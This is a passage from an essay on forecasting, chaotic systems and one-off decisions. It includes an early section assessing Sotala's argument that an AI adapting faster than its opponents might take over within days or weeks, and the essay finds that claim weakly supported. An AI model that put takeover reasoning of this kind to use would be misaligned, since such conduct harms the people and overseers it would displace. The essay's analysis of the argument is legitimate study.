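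Plans like these reduce the need for long-range forecasts. In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen analysed a model in which decision-makers adjust to a changing environment. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjusting is expensive. Barak and Edelman's chief executive may therefore not need a ten-year forecast if the company can change course every few months.

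Steering is also limited, because the agent must observe the system before the errors grow too large and be able to act strongly enough to correct them. AI Impacts points out that anyone trying to control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their efforts daily. An agent that loses access to a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Opponents can steer too, and in some situations no plan is safe. In matching pennies, the guesser cannot win more than half the time against a fair coin unless she can see or influence it.

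Sotala takes a middle position. He accepts that an AI couldn't write a single plan that allows for every possibility, but expects that it could respond to events faster and better than its opponents. Chess players can't calculate a whole game from the first move either, yet experts beat novices by responding well to each new position. He cites research suggesting that people can keep track of only about three causes and six steps when imagining how a situation will develop. An AI could consider many more and correct its model when events differed from its predictions.

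He concludes from this that an AI might become dominant within days or weeks. That conclusion is much less secure than his point about adapting, because it rests mainly on his knowing of no minimum time a takeover would need. This leaves a fast takeover possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

### Delays that thinking cannot remove

An AI that adapts to events still has to wait for them to happen. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much each increase in intelligence would achieve, as an economist might ask what an extra worker adds to a farm. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence and lists five things that limit it:

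- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, so experiments on them take time too.
- Some questions need more data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people restrict what anyone may do. Clinical trials are one example.
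- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

Only the chaotic systems are unpredictable in the sense Heninger and Johnson discuss. The other limits would slow down an AI even in a perfectly predictable world. Suppose a research project takes 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments that nobody can speed up. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would finish in just over 40 weeks instead of 100, about two and a half times as fast.

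Amodei thinks a very intelligent AI would gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His forecast is optimistic, and his company sells AI, but it shows that a person can accept every limit on the list and still reject the strong argument, because a tenfold increase in speed would be an enormous gain over human researchers.

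### Bad luck and bad judgement

According to the modest argument, an ideal reasoner will sometimes be wrong, but "wrong" can mean either unlucky or guilty of bad judgement. Suppose a surgeon can choose between two operations that differ only in their success rates, 90% and 70%. She should choose the 90% operation, and if it fails, she has had bad luck. A colleague who chooses the 70% operation has shown bad judgement, even if his patient recovers.

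One failure is therefore weak evidence about the judgement of the person who made the decision. If nine surgeons in ten choose the better operation, then of every 1,000 patients, 90 have a failed operation after a good choice and 30 after a bad one, so three-quarters of the failures follow good judgement. The difference between surgeons becomes clear over many operations, because one who always chooses well should have about 10 failures in 100, and one who always chooses badly should have about 30.

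Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala quotes, say that skill and luck both matter a great deal in poker and warfare. The best moves reliably improve a player's chances without guaranteeing a win. A superhuman AI might be much better than people at such activities and still lose often. If it made 20 independent decisions that each had a 90% chance of success, it would have only a 12% chance of succeeding at all of them. A single failure would not show that a person would have done better.

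If a calibrated agent gives each of 1,000 actions a 90% chance of success, about 100 will fail. The agent can't tell in advance which ones, but it can prepare for failure. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million and a backup that prevents the loss costs $50,000. At a 10% risk of failure, the backup prevents an average loss of $100,000, so it is worth buying. An overconfident agent that puts the risk at 1% would value the backup at only $10,000 and wouldn't buy it. If the action then failed, the agent would have been unlucky, but it would also have been wrong to skip the backup.

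### Decisions that happen only once

Someone who makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of success, can rely on about 9,000 successes, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 60. A single decision with the same odds still has a 10% chance of failing, and if the failure is irreversible, later successes can't make up for it.

Even a very favourable bet can be dangerous for this reason. Suppose an investor can stake everything she owns on a bet that doubles her money with a 90% chance and otherwise leaves her with nothing. If she does this ten times in a row, she ends up with 357 times her starting money on average, but she has a 35% chance of ending with 1,024 times her starting money and a 65% chance of ending with nothing.

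Probabilities are still useful for a single decision. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency rules acts as if maximising the average value of the outcome, even in a choice they face only once. The value doesn't have to be money. If losing everything would hurt the investor far more than doubling her fortune would help her, she should refuse the first bet.

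Probabilities for a one-off decision are hard to check because there is no long record to compare them with. The only nuclear war was in 1945, and the AI Futures Project reports wide disagreement about the chance of another. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Better reasoning might narrow that range, but a single outcome would not show whose estimate had been best.

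Sometimes the agent can wait for an observation before it decides. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million, so acting now gains $40 million on average. A test due next month will show which outcome would occur. If the agent waits and acts only if the result is good, it gains $90 million on average, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than $50 million. If the agent has already worked out everything its data imply, thinking for another month instead of waiting for the test would gain it nothing. A faster thinker reaches that point sooner, so it may spend more of its time waiting.

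In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which they consider mostly stochastic (aleatoric) and unlikely to be resolved by more observations. The AI Futures Project replies that unknown facts could be decisive there too, such as whether a leader is already planning an invasion. Both may be right about different decisions. A spy might discover an existing invasion plan, but no observation today would reveal the plans of a leader who takes office in ten years.

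Waiting can also be a mistake. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators were reluctant to act on Covid pandemic forecasts that still rested on unproven assumptions. If cases double every three days, they grow fivefold during a one-week delay. An agent that waits for certainty in such a situation may get its answer too late to act on it.

General Dwight Eisenhower faced both considerations in June 1944. He had planned the Allied landings in Normandy for the 5th but postponed them by a day because of bad weather. Forecasters then predicted a short break in the storm, and he ordered the landings to go ahead. If he had waited for a surer forecast, he could have missed the suitable tides, which would not return for about two weeks. He wrote a note accepting the blame in case the landings failed.

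The landings succeeded. On 19 June, around the time of the next suitable tides, a severe storm struck the Channel and wrecked one of the Allies' artificial harbours. Eisenhower's decision avoided that storm only by luck, because nobody could have forecast it two weeks earlier.
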